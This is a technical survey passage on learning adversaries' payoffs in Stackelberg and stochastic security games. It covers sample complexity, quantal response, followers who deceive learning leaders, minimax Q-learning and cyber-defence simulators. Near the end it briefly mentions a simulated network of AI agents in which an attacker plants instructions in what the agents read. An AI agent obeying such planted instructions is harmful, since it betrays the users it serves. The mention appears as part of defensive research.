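Bacchiocchi, Bollini and colleagues (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games*, extend the search to a leader with m actions and a follower with n. The commitments to which action j is a best response form a region. If p_i is the probability of the leader's action i, and u_F is the follower's payoff, the region consists of all commitments that satisfy

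Σ p_i [u_F(i, j) − u_F(i, k)] ≥ 0 for every other action k.

Each constraint is linear in the probabilities, so the regions have flat borders, and the coefficients of a border are payoff differences up to a common scale. The algorithm maps the regions one at a time:

1. Draw a commitment at random from the part of the space not yet mapped, and observe the response j.
2. Take the whole space as a first estimate of j's region, and test a commitment just inside each of its corners.
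3. If the response near some corner is not j, search between two commitments with different responses until a border point appears. Find enough points to fix the border, and cut the estimate along it.
4. Once every corner passes, the region is complete. Return to step 1 until the regions fill the space.

The leader's best commitment is always a corner of some region, so the leader then compares its payoffs at the corners. Testing just inside a corner avoids relying on what the follower chooses at the corner itself, where the follower may be indifferent. An earlier algorithm by Peng and colleagues (2019) assumed that the follower would break such ties in whatever way the algorithm needed.

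With probability at least 1 − ζ, the new algorithm finds an optimal commitment within roughly

n² [ m⁷ L log(1/ζ) + C(m + n, m) ]

trials, ignoring logarithmic factors. L is the number of bits needed to write down a payoff, and C(m + n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from m + n, which bounds the number of corners. That number is 6 for two servers, 184,756 when each side has ten actions, and about 138 billion when each has twenty. If either side has a fixed number of actions, the bound grows only polynomially. Peng and colleagues proved that exponential growth is otherwise unavoidable in the worst case.

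Bacchiocchi and colleagues also found that choosing starting points with unlimited precision can slow the search. A random starting point may lie extremely close to a border, and the search must then keep halving its interval until it can tell the two apart. They therefore draw the points from a grid. A grid point may fall exactly on a border and stop the algorithm from finishing, so the guarantee holds only with probability 1 − ζ.

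A defender must undergo an attack for every trial, so a company protecting a payment server cannot run thousands of trials as a website testing prices can. The attacker must also know the odds in each trial, and Muthukumar and Sahai's results suggest that it may need many nights of observation to learn them.

### Why a noisy attacker reveals more

Each response from a perfectly rational attacker reveals very little about its payoffs. If the defender always guards B, the attacker hits A whether A is worth 0.3 or 0.01 to it. People make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would reduce their payoff more. The quantal response model gives action j a probability proportional to exp(λu_j), where u_j is the action's expected payoff and λ measures how reliably the player picks the better option.

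*Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) shows that these mistakes make payoffs much easier to learn. It cites experiments with human subjects that put λ at 7.6 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the thief values A at 0.3 and B at 0.1. If the defender always guards B, the thief's odds of hitting A are exp(7.6 × 0.3) to 1, so it hits A 91% of the time. If the defender always guards A, the thief hits B 68% of the time. Taking the logarithm of each set of odds and dividing by 7.6 gives 0.3 and 0.1. If the defender knows λ, two commitments with no randomness therefore reveal both values, not just their ratio.

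In general, m commitments are enough if the leader sees the exact response probabilities, however many actions the follower has. What remains unknown is a constant that the leader could add to all the follower's payoffs for a given leader action, and this never affects the follower's choice. A leader who sees only individual responses needs a number of trials proportional to

m log(mn/d) / (ρε²)

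to recover the payoffs to within ε/λ on average, with a probability of failure of at most d. Here ρ is the smallest probability of any response. In the two-server example, 100 nights of each commitment would give standard errors of about 0.05 for A and 0.03 for B.

The defender learns less when the attacker's choices contain little noise. If λ were 76, a thief facing a guard on B would hit B about once in eight billion nights, and the defender would learn almost nothing about A. Wu and colleagues therefore replace any commitment that nearly always draws the same response with a more mixed one. This helped in their simulations, though performance still worsened as the follower approached perfect rationality. In their experiments, which used only synthetic games, the method also seemed to tolerate some departure from the quantal response formula.

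Payoffs that a perfect responder would never reveal can also matter to the leader. In one example, the follower has an action that always earns it 0.1 less than the alternative. A leader who assumes the follower will never use this action picks an option expecting to earn 1.1. With λ = 7.6, the follower uses the action 32% of the time, and the leader loses about 31 on average.

### Attackers who know that someone is studying them

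We have assumed so far that the attacker responds according to its true payoffs. If it knows that the defender will use its responses to choose a commitment, it can respond as if it had different payoffs.

The saboteur, who gains 1 from A and 3 from B, benefits most from deceiving the defender. If it attacks according to its true payoffs, the defender learns to guard A 25% of the time. The saboteur then hits B and earns 0.75, while the defender loses 0.25. If it instead hits A whenever the defender guards A less than 79% of the time, and otherwise hits B, it looks like an attacker who values A almost four times as much as B. The defender's best commitment against such an attacker is to guard A 79% of the time, so the saboteur hits B and earns 2.37, while the defender loses 0.79. The thief can use the same trick but gains only 0.04, because its true payoffs already make it switch from A to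 B when the defender guards A 75% of the time.

The saboteur cannot push the defender's losses much higher. The defender can guard A 80% of the time and lose at most 0.8 whatever the attacker does, and it would do so if the attacker's apparent payoffs offered nothing better. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) proves that a follower can induce an outcome if and only if that outcome gives the leader at least its maximin value, which is the most the leader can guarantee against any response (here, a loss of at most 0.8).

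To steer the leader to a chosen commitment, the follower threatens to answer any commitment the leader would otherwise prefer with a response that hurts the leader. Its responses must still look like those of a player with fixed payoffs. For such a player, the commitments that draw the same response form a region with flat borders, so a leader who found other borders would know that something was wrong. Birmpas and colleagues show that this requirement does not leave the follower worse off, and that it can compute suitable fake payoffs in polynomial time. If several commitments are then equally good for the leader, the follower can, except in degenerate games, make its preferred one the unique best by giving up an arbitrarily small amount of its own payoff.

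Against the best-disguised saboteur, the defender's loss is therefore almost exactly what it could have guaranteed without learning anything. As long as the follower keeps up the deception, it can lower the leader's payoff by at most the difference between the leader's best commitment payoff and its maximin value. That difference is 0.55 against the saboteur and 0.05 against the thief. It is zero in a zero-sum game, where the two values are equal.

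The bound fails if the attacker stops pretending once the defender stops learning. A thief who has passed for a saboteur faces a defender who guards A only 25% of the time. The thief can then hit A and earn 2.25, while the defender loses 3. That hit exposes the deception, so a defender who keeps watching can limit the damage to a few stages.

### How often deception pays

Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, study a follower who can deceive the leader only by imitating another type from a known list, and who must keep imitating it to the end. They construct games in which a leader who ignores this possibility earns almost nothing, while a leader who plans for it carefully would earn half the maximum payoff.

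Deception did much less harm in their random games, where a leader who trusted a deceitful follower usually earned nearly as much as it would have from an honest one. It did the most harm when the players' interests partly conflicted, because the types were almost the same in nearly zero-sum games, and the follower's gain was less likely to be the leader's loss when their interests were unrelated. The harm grew with the number of types, shrank with the number of actions, and was greater when some types were more hostile than others.

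A follower's deception can even help the leader. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. A leader who knows this commits to defecting. If the follower convincingly pretends to prefer cooperating when the leader cooperates, the leader commits to cooperating and both end up better off.

Games with several moves are open to the same manipulation. Chen, Deng and Li (2022), in *Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games*, let the follower report a payoff function before the leader commits to a plan for a whole game tree. In one of their trees, a false report raises the follower's payoff from 3 to 4. A smaller example works in the same way. An attacker enters one server, and the defender then either keeps it running or cuts its power:

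| | Defender keeps running | Defender cuts the power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker enters A | Attacker gains 4, defender loses 2 | Attacker gains 0, defender loses 4 |
| Attacker enters B | Attacker gains 3, defender loses 1 | Attacker gains 1, defender loses 3 |

If the defender knows these payoffs, it commits to cutting the power on A and keeping B running, and the attacker enters B and gains 3. If the attacker has convinced the defender that it has no use for B, threatening to cut the power on A seems pointless, so the defender commits to keeping A running and the attacker gains 4.

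The maximin value is again the exact limit when the leader commits to definite actions. Meeting this limit is not enough when the leader can randomise, because the follower must also choose false payoffs that make its responses optimal at every later point in the tree. Chen and colleagues find the exact conditions recursively and show that the follower can still compute its best lie in polynomial time.

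### Planning for deception

A leader who expects deception can commit to a menu, which lists the odds it will use for each type that the follower might appear to be. In Gan and colleagues' main example, a ranger patrols one of two areas while a poacher attacks one of them. Two kinds of poacher are equally likely:

- A specialist gains 3 from a successful attack on area 1 and 1/3 from one on area 2.
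- A generalist gains 1 from either.

Both lose 1 if they meet the ranger. The ranger gains 1 from catching a poacher in area 1 and 0.99 in area 2, and loses 1 by missing a poacher.

The ranger patrols area 1 three-quarters of the time against a known specialist, earning 0.5, and half the time against a known generalist, earning 0. The specialist does better by imitating the generalist, because it earns 1 instead of 0 from attacking area 1 if the ranger patrols there only half the time. The ranger then earns 0 against either kind.

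The ranger can solve this by patrolling area 1 very slightly more than half the time when the poacher appears to be a generalist. A real generalist then prefers area 2, so a specialist must also attack area 2 to pass as one. The specialist expects to lose about 1/3 there, so it does better by revealing its type. The ranger earns 0.2475 on average, compared with 0.25 if it knew the types and 0 from the best single set of patrol probabilities for both types.

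Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for finding the best menu can guarantee much more than a 1/K share of the best possible payoff, where K is the number of types. The problem becomes a linear program if the leader may also randomise between several entries for the same type and must make honest reporting every type's best choice.

A menu still requires a list of types and a prior over them. Birmpas and colleagues consider the best menu very challenging to compute when the follower may imitate any payoffs. A defender without a credible list can always play its maximin strategy, which in the two-server game means guarding A 80% of the time.

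### Inferring payoffs from equilibrium play

A defender may use inverse game theory instead of experimenting, looking for payoffs that would make the play recorded in earlier contests an equilibrium. Wu and colleagues report a result by Volodymyr Kuleshov and Okke Schrijvers that finding such payoffs from a set of correlated equilibria is NP-hard unless the game has special structure.

The two-server game shows a more basic difficulty. In a simultaneous mixed equilibrium, the attacker's gains affect only the probabilities with which the defender guards each server. An analyst who wants to know what the attacker values must therefore look at how often the defender guards each server, rather than how often the attacker hits it.

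The analyst also needs to know how the state changes. If the records show that the defender guarded A 66% of the time, the ratio of A's value to B's for the attacker depends on what the analyst assumes about expulsion and the discount factor. With a 1/2 chance of expulsion after a failed hit and a discount factor of 0.9, A was worth about three times as much as B. An analyst who knew about expulsion but thought the discount factor was 0.5 would put the ratio at 2.2, and one who treated every stage as a separate game would put it at 1.9. All three conclusions fit the same records, so an analyst cannot separate the attacker's values from its patience using only guards and hits in a single state.

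The inference also assumes that the earlier defender knew the attacker's payoffs. If that defender was guessing, how it guarded reflects its guess. The museum guard in Zhang and colleagues' example made a related mistake by trusting records of one thief when it faced another with the opposite preferences.

### A guessed list of types

A defender can guess how attackers behave instead of assuming equilibrium. In a stochastic Bayesian game, a type includes a rule for choosing actions, so the defender can list several rules, compare their predictions with what it sees, and plan against the likelier ones. Albrecht and colleagues study when this still works if the list is wrong.

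Suppose the defender's list of possible intruders contains a thief, who hits target A 80% of the time and target B otherwise, and a saboteur, who hits A 20% of the time. The real intruder is a spy who hits A 60% of the time. Each hit on A multiplies the odds of a thief by 4, and each hit on B divides them by 4. If the defender starts with even odds, then after 30 hits on A and 20 on B the odds are about a million to one in favour of the thief. The defender is then almost certain that the intruder will hit A 80% of the time, although the true rate is 60%.

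In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave a condition under which predictions in repeated games become correct, and Albrecht and colleagues show that their result carries over to stochastic Bayesian games. The condition is that every event with positive probability in reality must also have positive probability under the defender's beliefs. The defender's list of types need not include the true one. An intruder who hits A 60% of the time for its first 20 stages and then behaves exactly like the listed thief meets the condition, so the defender's predictions become correct. The spy does not meet it, because 60% of its hits are certain to fall on A in the long run, and that event has probability zero under the list.

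Albrecht and colleagues also consider whether an agent with a wrong list can still complete its task, such as expelling the intruder. They show that a form of optimality is preserved if the guessed and true behaviours are related by a probabilistic bisimulation, which pairs the situations of two processes so that paired situations lead to paired situations with the same probabilities. For example, suppose the list doesn't distinguish an intruder who copies payment records from one who deletes them. This does no harm to a defender who cares only about expulsion, if both kinds hit A equally often in every situation.

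If the attacker's type can change during play, it matters how the defender combines evidence. Most earlier work multiplies the probabilities of the observed actions under each type. If the type is redrawn at random at every stage and is the thief 60% of the time, the probability this method gives to the thief approaches 1, although the attacker is the saboteur in 40% of the stages. Albrecht and colleagues analyse other rules that the defender can use to recognise random or correlated changes of type.

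In their experiments, the prior also had a lasting effect on payoffs, and the size of the effect depended on how far ahead the agent planned. Automatically computed priors had consistent effects, so a defender does not have to rely on an expert's guess.

Bayes' rule only compares the types on the defender's list, so to detect a wrong list the defender has to test whether the most probable type fits the evidence. A thief who hits A 80% of the time should produce about 40 hits on A in 50 stages. The spy's 30 hits are about 3.5 standard deviations too few, so a simple test rejects the thief even though Bayes' rule favours it by a million to one. Albrecht and colleagues developed an automatic test that combines several such statistics and works out their expected distribution during play.

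Albrecht and colleagues cite work by John Nachbar and others showing that, in certain games, players who form beliefs about each other's strategies cannot predict correctly while also responding optimally to their predictions.

### Learning payoffs while steering the players

*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, November 2026) replaces the assumption of equilibrium with the assumption that players learn without regret, meaning that each player's average regret per round shrinks to zero. A player's regret is how much more it would have earned by using the best fixed strategy from the start. A mediator, who is not one of the players, knows the rules of the game and its own aims but not the players' payoffs. It can recommend actions and pay the players, and it sees only how each round turns out.

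The mediator learns players' payoffs by offering bonuses for particular actions. If a player's best action earns it 0.3 more than action *a*, a bonus of 0.75 for choosing *a* makes *a* the best action by 0.45, so a no-regret player soon chooses it in most rounds. A bonus well below 0.3 has little effect on the player's choices. A bonus close to 0.3 leaves the player nearly indifferent, so its choices give little information. The mediator therefore tests two bonuses, one on each side of the middle of the range of payoff gaps it still considers possible, so that at least one is far enough from the true gap of 0.3 to give a clear result. When there are several players, it also pays the others to hold their actions nearly fixed during the test.

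Learning all the payoff differences to within ε takes a number of rounds proportional to 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. No method can improve on this dependence on ε in the worst case.

While it learns, the mediator also steers the players towards the extensive-form correlated equilibrium it prefers. In such an equilibrium, the mediator recommends an action whenever a player has to move, and no player gains by disobeying. It uses about T^(3/4) of the first T rounds for learning, or roughly 32,000 out of a million. In the other rounds, it pays a small bonus when everyone obeys, and a large one to any player who obeys when someone else does not.

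Three quantities then shrink with high probability, again ignoring logarithmic factors:

| Quantity | Rate | Rounds needed to halve it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gap between actual and intended play | T^(−1/4) | 16 times as many |
| Mediator's shortfall from its best equilibrium | T^(−1/4) | 16 times as many |
| Average payment per round | T^(−1/8) | 256 times as many |

The total payment keeps growing, roughly as T^(7/8), even as the average falls.

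The players must learn without regret separately in each context, a label that the mediator attaches to each round. A player must resume learning where it left off when an old context returns, and start afresh in a new one. This assumption is stronger than the usual one, and Yorulmaz and Başar name relaxing it as an open problem. It also excludes the deception described above, because a player who acts on false payoffs throughout a test loses something in almost every round. Its regret therefore grows in proportion to the length of the test, which is faster than the assumption allows.

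The number of tests can also be very large, because in games with several moves the mediator tests payoff differences for every combination of complete plans. If the two-server game lasts three stages and both sides see all past actions, each side has 21 situations to plan for, which gives 2⁴² combinations, more than four trillion. Yorulmaz and Başar ran experiments on a two-action coordination game and a simplified form of poker, and all three quantities fell in both games. They leave Markov games as future work.

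## Learning from one's own payoffs and the shared state

A defender can also ignore what the attacker wants. It watches the state and its own losses, and shifts towards the actions that have led to the smallest losses. This requires each side to see its payoffs as they arrive. Zhang and colleagues did not let players see their payoffs in this way in their model, because a defender in a zero-sum game could work out the attacker's type from its own losses.

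### Minimax Q-learning

Ordinary Q-learning keeps one estimate of the long-run payoff for each state and action. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, adapted it to two-player zero-sum stochastic games by adding the opponent's action to the table. The defender stores Q(z, b, a) for its own action b and the attacker's action a in state z, along with a value V(z) for each state. At every stage it goes through these steps:

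1. In state z, choose b from the current mixed strategy for that state, or occasionally at random.
2. Observe its own payoff r, the attacker's action a and the next state z′.
3. Change Q(z, b, a) to (1 − α)Q(z, b, a) + α(r + δV(z′)), where α is the learning rate.
4. Treat the entries for state z as a matrix game, and use linear programming to find the mixed strategy with the highest worst-case payoff.
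5. Set V(z) to that worst-case payoff and lower α slightly.

This is Shapley's recursion applied to one state at a time, with observed transitions in place of known probabilities.

Suppose a successful hit on either server gives the defender a payoff of −1. In the state "inside", the defender's entries are −0.5 if it guards the server the attacker hits and −1.5 if it guards the other, so it guards each half the time and V is −1. It now guards A and the attacker hits B. With δ = 0.9, the target is −1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −1.9, and a learning rate of 0.1 moves the entry for this pair of actions from −1.5 to −1.54. The defender's best mix is now to guard A 49% of the time, and V falls to −1.01.

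None of the steps uses the attacker's payoffs. Even if the game is not zero-sum, the defender learns the most it can guarantee itself against any attacker. When c = 1/2 and the defender loses 4 from a hit on A and 1 from a hit on B, minimax Q-learning should lead it to guard A about 70% of the time, which caps its expected total loss at 2.94. It loses the same amount in the simultaneous equilibrium against a known attacker who values the servers equally. Knowing the attacker's payoffs helps this defender only if it can also commit to a strategy, which cuts the loss to 1.54.

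The estimates become reliable only if every pair of actions keeps occurring in every state, and the attacker chooses one action in each pair. If the attacker never hits B, the defender's entries for hits on B stay at their starting values. Littman starts every entry at 1, the reward for a goal in the test game described below. A defender who copied this would think hits on B were harmless and leave B open. The defender can avoid this by starting entries at the losses it already knows.

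Littman tested minimax Q-learning on a simple soccer game played on a four-by-five grid. Each player moves one square or stands still, the two moves take effect in random order, and a player who walks into the other loses the ball. Littman trained two policies with minimax Q-learning and two with ordinary Q-learning for a million steps each, then froze them and trained a new challenger to beat each one.

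| Learner | Trained against | Games won against a hand-written opponent | Games won against its challenger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minimax Q | Random player | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax Q | Copy of itself | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Ordinary Q | Random player | 26.1% | 0% |
| Ordinary Q | Copy of itself | 76.3% | 0% |

Ordinary Q-learning produces deterministic policies, and in this game every deterministic attack has a perfect defence, so its policies never scored against their challengers. One of them won 76.3% of its games against the hand-written opponent, but this was luck, because it happened to block everything that opponent did. A fully trained minimax policy would win half its games against any challenger. Littman describes the better of his two minimax policies as only barely beatable, which overstates its strength, since it won only 37.5% of its games against its challenger.

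### Why Nash Q-learning needs the opponent's rewards

In a general-sum game, a player may want an equilibrium and not just a guaranteed minimum payoff. Hu and Wellman (2003), in *Nash Q-Learning for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, replace the worst-case payoff in the update with the payoff from a Nash equilibrium of the current Q-values. To find that equilibrium, the learner needs a second table of the opponent's Q-values, which it can update only by observing the opponent's rewards.

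A defender that does not know the attacker's payoffs cannot calculate even its own mixed equilibrium strategy, because that strategy depends on them. Sengupta and Kambhampati's Stackelberg Q-learning also needs the attacker's payoffs, and they took both sides' payoffs from a simulator.

Even when players see each other's rewards, Hu and Wellman prove convergence only under restrictions on the one-stage games that arise during learning. In their experiments, learning always converged in a grid game with one set of equilibrium Q-values but sometimes failed to converge in another that had three. Players were still more likely to reach a jointly optimal path with their method than with ordinary Q-learning.

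### What separate learners cannot reach

Many practical systems use independent Q-learning, in which each side runs ordinary Q-learning and treats its opponent as part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán points out that this treatment is exact if the opponent's strategy is fixed but wrong if the opponent is also learning, because the environment then changes in response to the learner.

The difficulty goes beyond Q-learning. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a learning rule uncoupled if a player's adjustments may depend on everyone's current strategies and its own payoffs, but not on other players' payoffs. Players with private payoffs can use only uncoupled rules. Hart and Mas-Colell proved that no uncoupled rule reaches Nash equilibrium in every game, even among games that each have only one equilibrium. The theorem covers rules that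 run in continuous time, respond smoothly to current strategies, and would close in on the equilibrium at a steady rate. It does not assume that the players are rational.

Their example with finitely many actions has three players, but the argument also works for one stage of the two-server game. Let x be the probability that the defender guards A, and y the probability that the attacker hits A. At equilibrium, y has a value y* that depends only on the defender's losses, while x depends only on the attacker's gains.

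Now fix the defender's losses and suppose the attacker is playing y*. For any x, some attacker exists whose gains would make that x the equilibrium. Guarding A 60% of the time, for instance, is right against an attacker who values A one and a half times as much as B. At an equilibrium the defender must stay put. Since its rule cannot depend on the attacker's gains, it must stay put at every x whenever the attacker plays y*, so nothing corrects a defender whose own odds are wrong. The same holds for the attacker. Close to the equilibrium (x*, y*), the two sides therefore move approximately according to

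dx/dt = m(y − y*) and dy/dt = n(x − x*)

for some constants m and n. If m and n have opposite signs, the strategies circle the equilibrium. If they have the same sign, almost every starting point leads away from it.

The argument does not apply to zero-sum games, because the defender's losses then determine the attacker's gains, and only one set of attacker payoffs is possible. But a defender who has no idea what the attacker wants cannot know that the game is zero-sum, since knowing this would reveal the attacker's payoffs.

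Hart and Mas-Colell cite uncoupled learning rules that converge to correlated equilibria, where a shared random signal coordinates the players, and others that stay near a Nash equilibrium most of the time but keep leaving it. They show in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that players who experiment at random and remember the last two periods can be sure of reaching a pure equilibrium if one exists, but the two-server game has none.

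### What separate learners can reach

If both players in a one-stage zero-sum game use no-regret learning, their average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium, though their current strategies may keep changing. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021), a survey, also describes individual Q-learning, which reaches approximate equilibrium in certain two-player games even though neither player sees the other's actions. In the minimal-information setting, the most extreme the survey covers, players may not even know they have an opponent.

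Changing states make learning harder, because the payoff from an action includes the value of the next state, and that value shifts while both sides learn. *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Payoff-Based Independent Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games* (2023) gives a learning rule that converges when both players use it. Each player needs only the state, its own actions and its own payoffs from a single continuous run of play, whereas minimax Q-learning also requires seeing the opponent's actions. The rule is also "rational", meaning that a player learns a best response to an opponent with a stationary strategy.

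The guarantee depends on the game being zero-sum over time as well as at each stage. *On the Heterogeneity of Independent Learning Dynamics in Zero-sum Stochastic Games* (2021) notes that a game that is zero-sum at each stage may not be zero-sum over time if the players discount the future differently. Suppose the defender could lose 2 to the attacker ten stages from now instead of 1 today. A defender with a discount factor of 0.9 counts the later loss as 0.70, and an attacker with a discount factor of 0.99 counts the later gain as 1.81. Both therefore prefer the delay. A patient attacker and an impatient defender can have some interests in common even if every theft is a pure transfer between them.

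For general-sum games, the best available target is a non-stationary coarse correlated equilibrium. Its recommendations may depend on the stage number as well as the state, and no player gains by deciding in advance to ignore them. The stationary version is PPAD-hard to find, but players can learn the non-stationary version in polynomial time with SPoCMAR, an algorithm by Daskalakis and colleagues. The players start out knowing only the number of states, the discount factor and their own actions. They learn the rest by playing the game repeatedly, ending each run once later payoffs hardly matter.

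The players need a shared source of random numbers. In the encryption game, they could use a public coin to choose between the two pure equilibria. This gives the attacker 1.5 and the defender −1 on average, and avoids the outcome where the attacker encrypts and the defender cuts the power. An intruder and its victim could in principle both watch a published lottery, but each would also have to want to run the algorithm. The algorithm's main improvement on earlier ones is that the data it needs grows linearly instead of exponentially with the number of players, which matters little with one attacker and one defender.

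### Exploiting a known learning rule

Littman warned that an opponent could steer a continually adapting learner into a bad policy and then exploit it. A learner can also be exploited without being steered. If the two-server defender always guards the server with the better record so far, an attacker who has watched the same stages can calculate which server that is and attack the other. The attacker then succeeds every time, compared with half the time against a defender who chooses by coin toss.

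Arslantas, Donmez and colleagues (2025), in *Omniscient Attacker in Stochastic Security Games with Interdependent Nodes*, extended this idea to a game with changing states. Their defender uses independent Q-learning and picks action b in state z with probability proportional to exp(Q(z, b)/τ), where a higher temperature τ makes its choices more random. The attacker knows this rule, the defender's rewards and every action taken, so it can keep an exact copy of the defender's Q-table. For the attacker, the game becomes a single-player decision problem whose state combines the condition of the network with the defender's Q-table. The attacker can then plan several stages ahead, taking into account how each attack will change what the defender does next.

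The network comes from Nguyen, Alpcan and Başar (2010), in *Stochastic Games for Security in Networks with Interdependent Nodes*, who let machines depend on one another. If the controller of a mobile network fails, for example, the transmitters connected to it stop working too. Arslantas and colleagues use three assets, each either compromised or not, which makes eight network states that both sides see. Each side picks one asset to attack or defend, or does nothing. With all three assets intact, their parameters imply:

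| Asset | Value to the attacker | Chance of success, undefended | Chance of success, defended | Expected gain, undefended | Expected gain, defended |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11 | 40% | 20% | 4.4 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 7 | 46% | 26% | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 22 | 43% | 23% | 9.5 | 5.1 |

(The printed formula takes the larger of each probability and 1, which would make every attack succeed. It is surely a slip for the smaller.)

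The defender's table has 36 entries that can take any value, so the attacker cannot list every possible table. Arslantas and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate how much each table is worth to the attacker, using five million samples in each of 50 rounds. They also proved a bound on the resulting error, but with their discount factor of 0.95 and τ = 1, it is informative only if every possible table lies within about two millionths of a sampled one. That is infeasible for tables of 36 numbers, so the evidence for the method comes from the experiments.

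In 50 trials of 2,000 episodes, the informed attacker earned more than an attacker who used independent Q-learning against the same defender. It also earned more than one who knew the defender's table but considered only the immediate gain, so planning ahead helped beyond predicting the defender's actions. A neural network with three hidden layers did better than one with none. The size of these gains appears only in charts.

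At higher temperatures the informed attacker earned more, but knowing the defender's rule gave it a smaller advantage over the ordinary learner. This is probably because a more random defender guards asset 3 less often, which helps any attacker, and is harder to predict. A good minimax strategy guarantees a limit on the defender's loss, even against an attacker who knows the strategy. Private payoffs also help the defender, because an attacker who doesn't know the defender's rewards cannot copy the defender's table exactly.

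### Equilibrium learning in simulated networks

Real networks are too complicated for tabular learning, so researchers train attackers and defenders in simulators. Lanier and Vorobeychik (2025) built *CyGym*, in which an attacker probes devices and runs exploits taken from a US government database. The defender can run detectors, reset devices to an earlier state, install updates or cut connections. It earns money from completed computing jobs and loses whatever the attacker gains, so the game is general-sum. The attacker may also have zero-day exploits, which the defender has never seen. Both sides know the probabilities of the possible exploits, but only the attacker knows which ones it has, as in Harsanyi's lottery. They modelled Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored campaign against critical US infrastructure, and found that equilibrium strategies tended to beat simple rules of thumb for both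 sides.

The usual method, policy-space response oracles, starts with a few complete policies for each side and repeats three steps:

1. Run the simulator many times for each pair of policies to estimate both sides' payoffs.
2. Find a mixed equilibrium of the resulting table.
3. Use reinforcement learning to train a new policy for each side that does as well as possible against the other side's mix, and add it to the table.

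Each policy learns from its own rewards, but finding the equilibrium requires both sides' payoffs. The analyst still has to guess the attacker's payoffs, so the method is a way of planning against an assumed attacker.

The first step is the slowest. Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games*, simulate only some of the pairs and predict the rest with a model trained on all earlier results. They choose pairs that the estimated equilibrium uses often and whose predicted payoffs are uncertain, plus a few at random. This works because errors about policies the opponent never plays cannot make a player's equilibrium mix worse. If the sides have n_D and n_A policies, of which the equilibrium uses s_D and s_A, only

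n_D s_A + n_A s_D − s_D s_A

pairs matter. With 21 policies per side and two in use on each, that is 80 pairs out of 441. With 12 in use on each side it is 360, and there is little to save.

Lanier and colleagues measure exploitability, the most that either side could gain by switching to another policy, as a fraction of the payoff range. The table shows exploitability after twelve rounds on two artificial games, one of them Colonel Blotto, where players divide soldiers among battlefields.

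| Game | New method | Best rival on the same budget | Random choice of pairs | Simulating every pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial payoffs | 0.024 | 0.091 | 0.113 | 0.036 |
| Colonel Blotto | 0.082 | 0.222 | 0.293 | 0.045 |

The first three methods used 256 simulated episodes, and full simulation of every pair used 784. The new method's small lead over full simulation in the first game was not statistically significant, and full simulation was clearly better at Colonel Blotto.

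They then tested the method on three network simulators. In CyGym, with 25 of 36 payoffs already known, the new method reached its lowest exploitability after simulating one more pair, while choosing pairs at random and the strongest competing method each needed most of the remaining eleven. The second simulator is a network of AI agents that read messages and use tools, and the attacker plants instructions in what the agents read. The new method again needed one extra pair, while a version that kept the predictions but chose pairs at random needed four. In Cyberwheel, every method that was able to simulate any pairs did about equally well, because the differences between policies were smaller than the noise.

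These scores measure only how well the players could do with the six or seven policies per side in the table. A real attacker might have a better policy that the training never found.

CyGym and the network of AI agents hide part of the state from each side. In CyGym, the attacker has to probe devices to find out how they are configured, and the defender has to detect which ones the attacker has compromised. In the network of agents, the defender's inspections return unreliable signals, and the attacker cannot see when the defender has reset an agent. The exploitability figures for both simulators therefore do not apply to games where both sides see the state. The linked-asset game of Arslantas and colleagues has a shared state, but it has only three assets.
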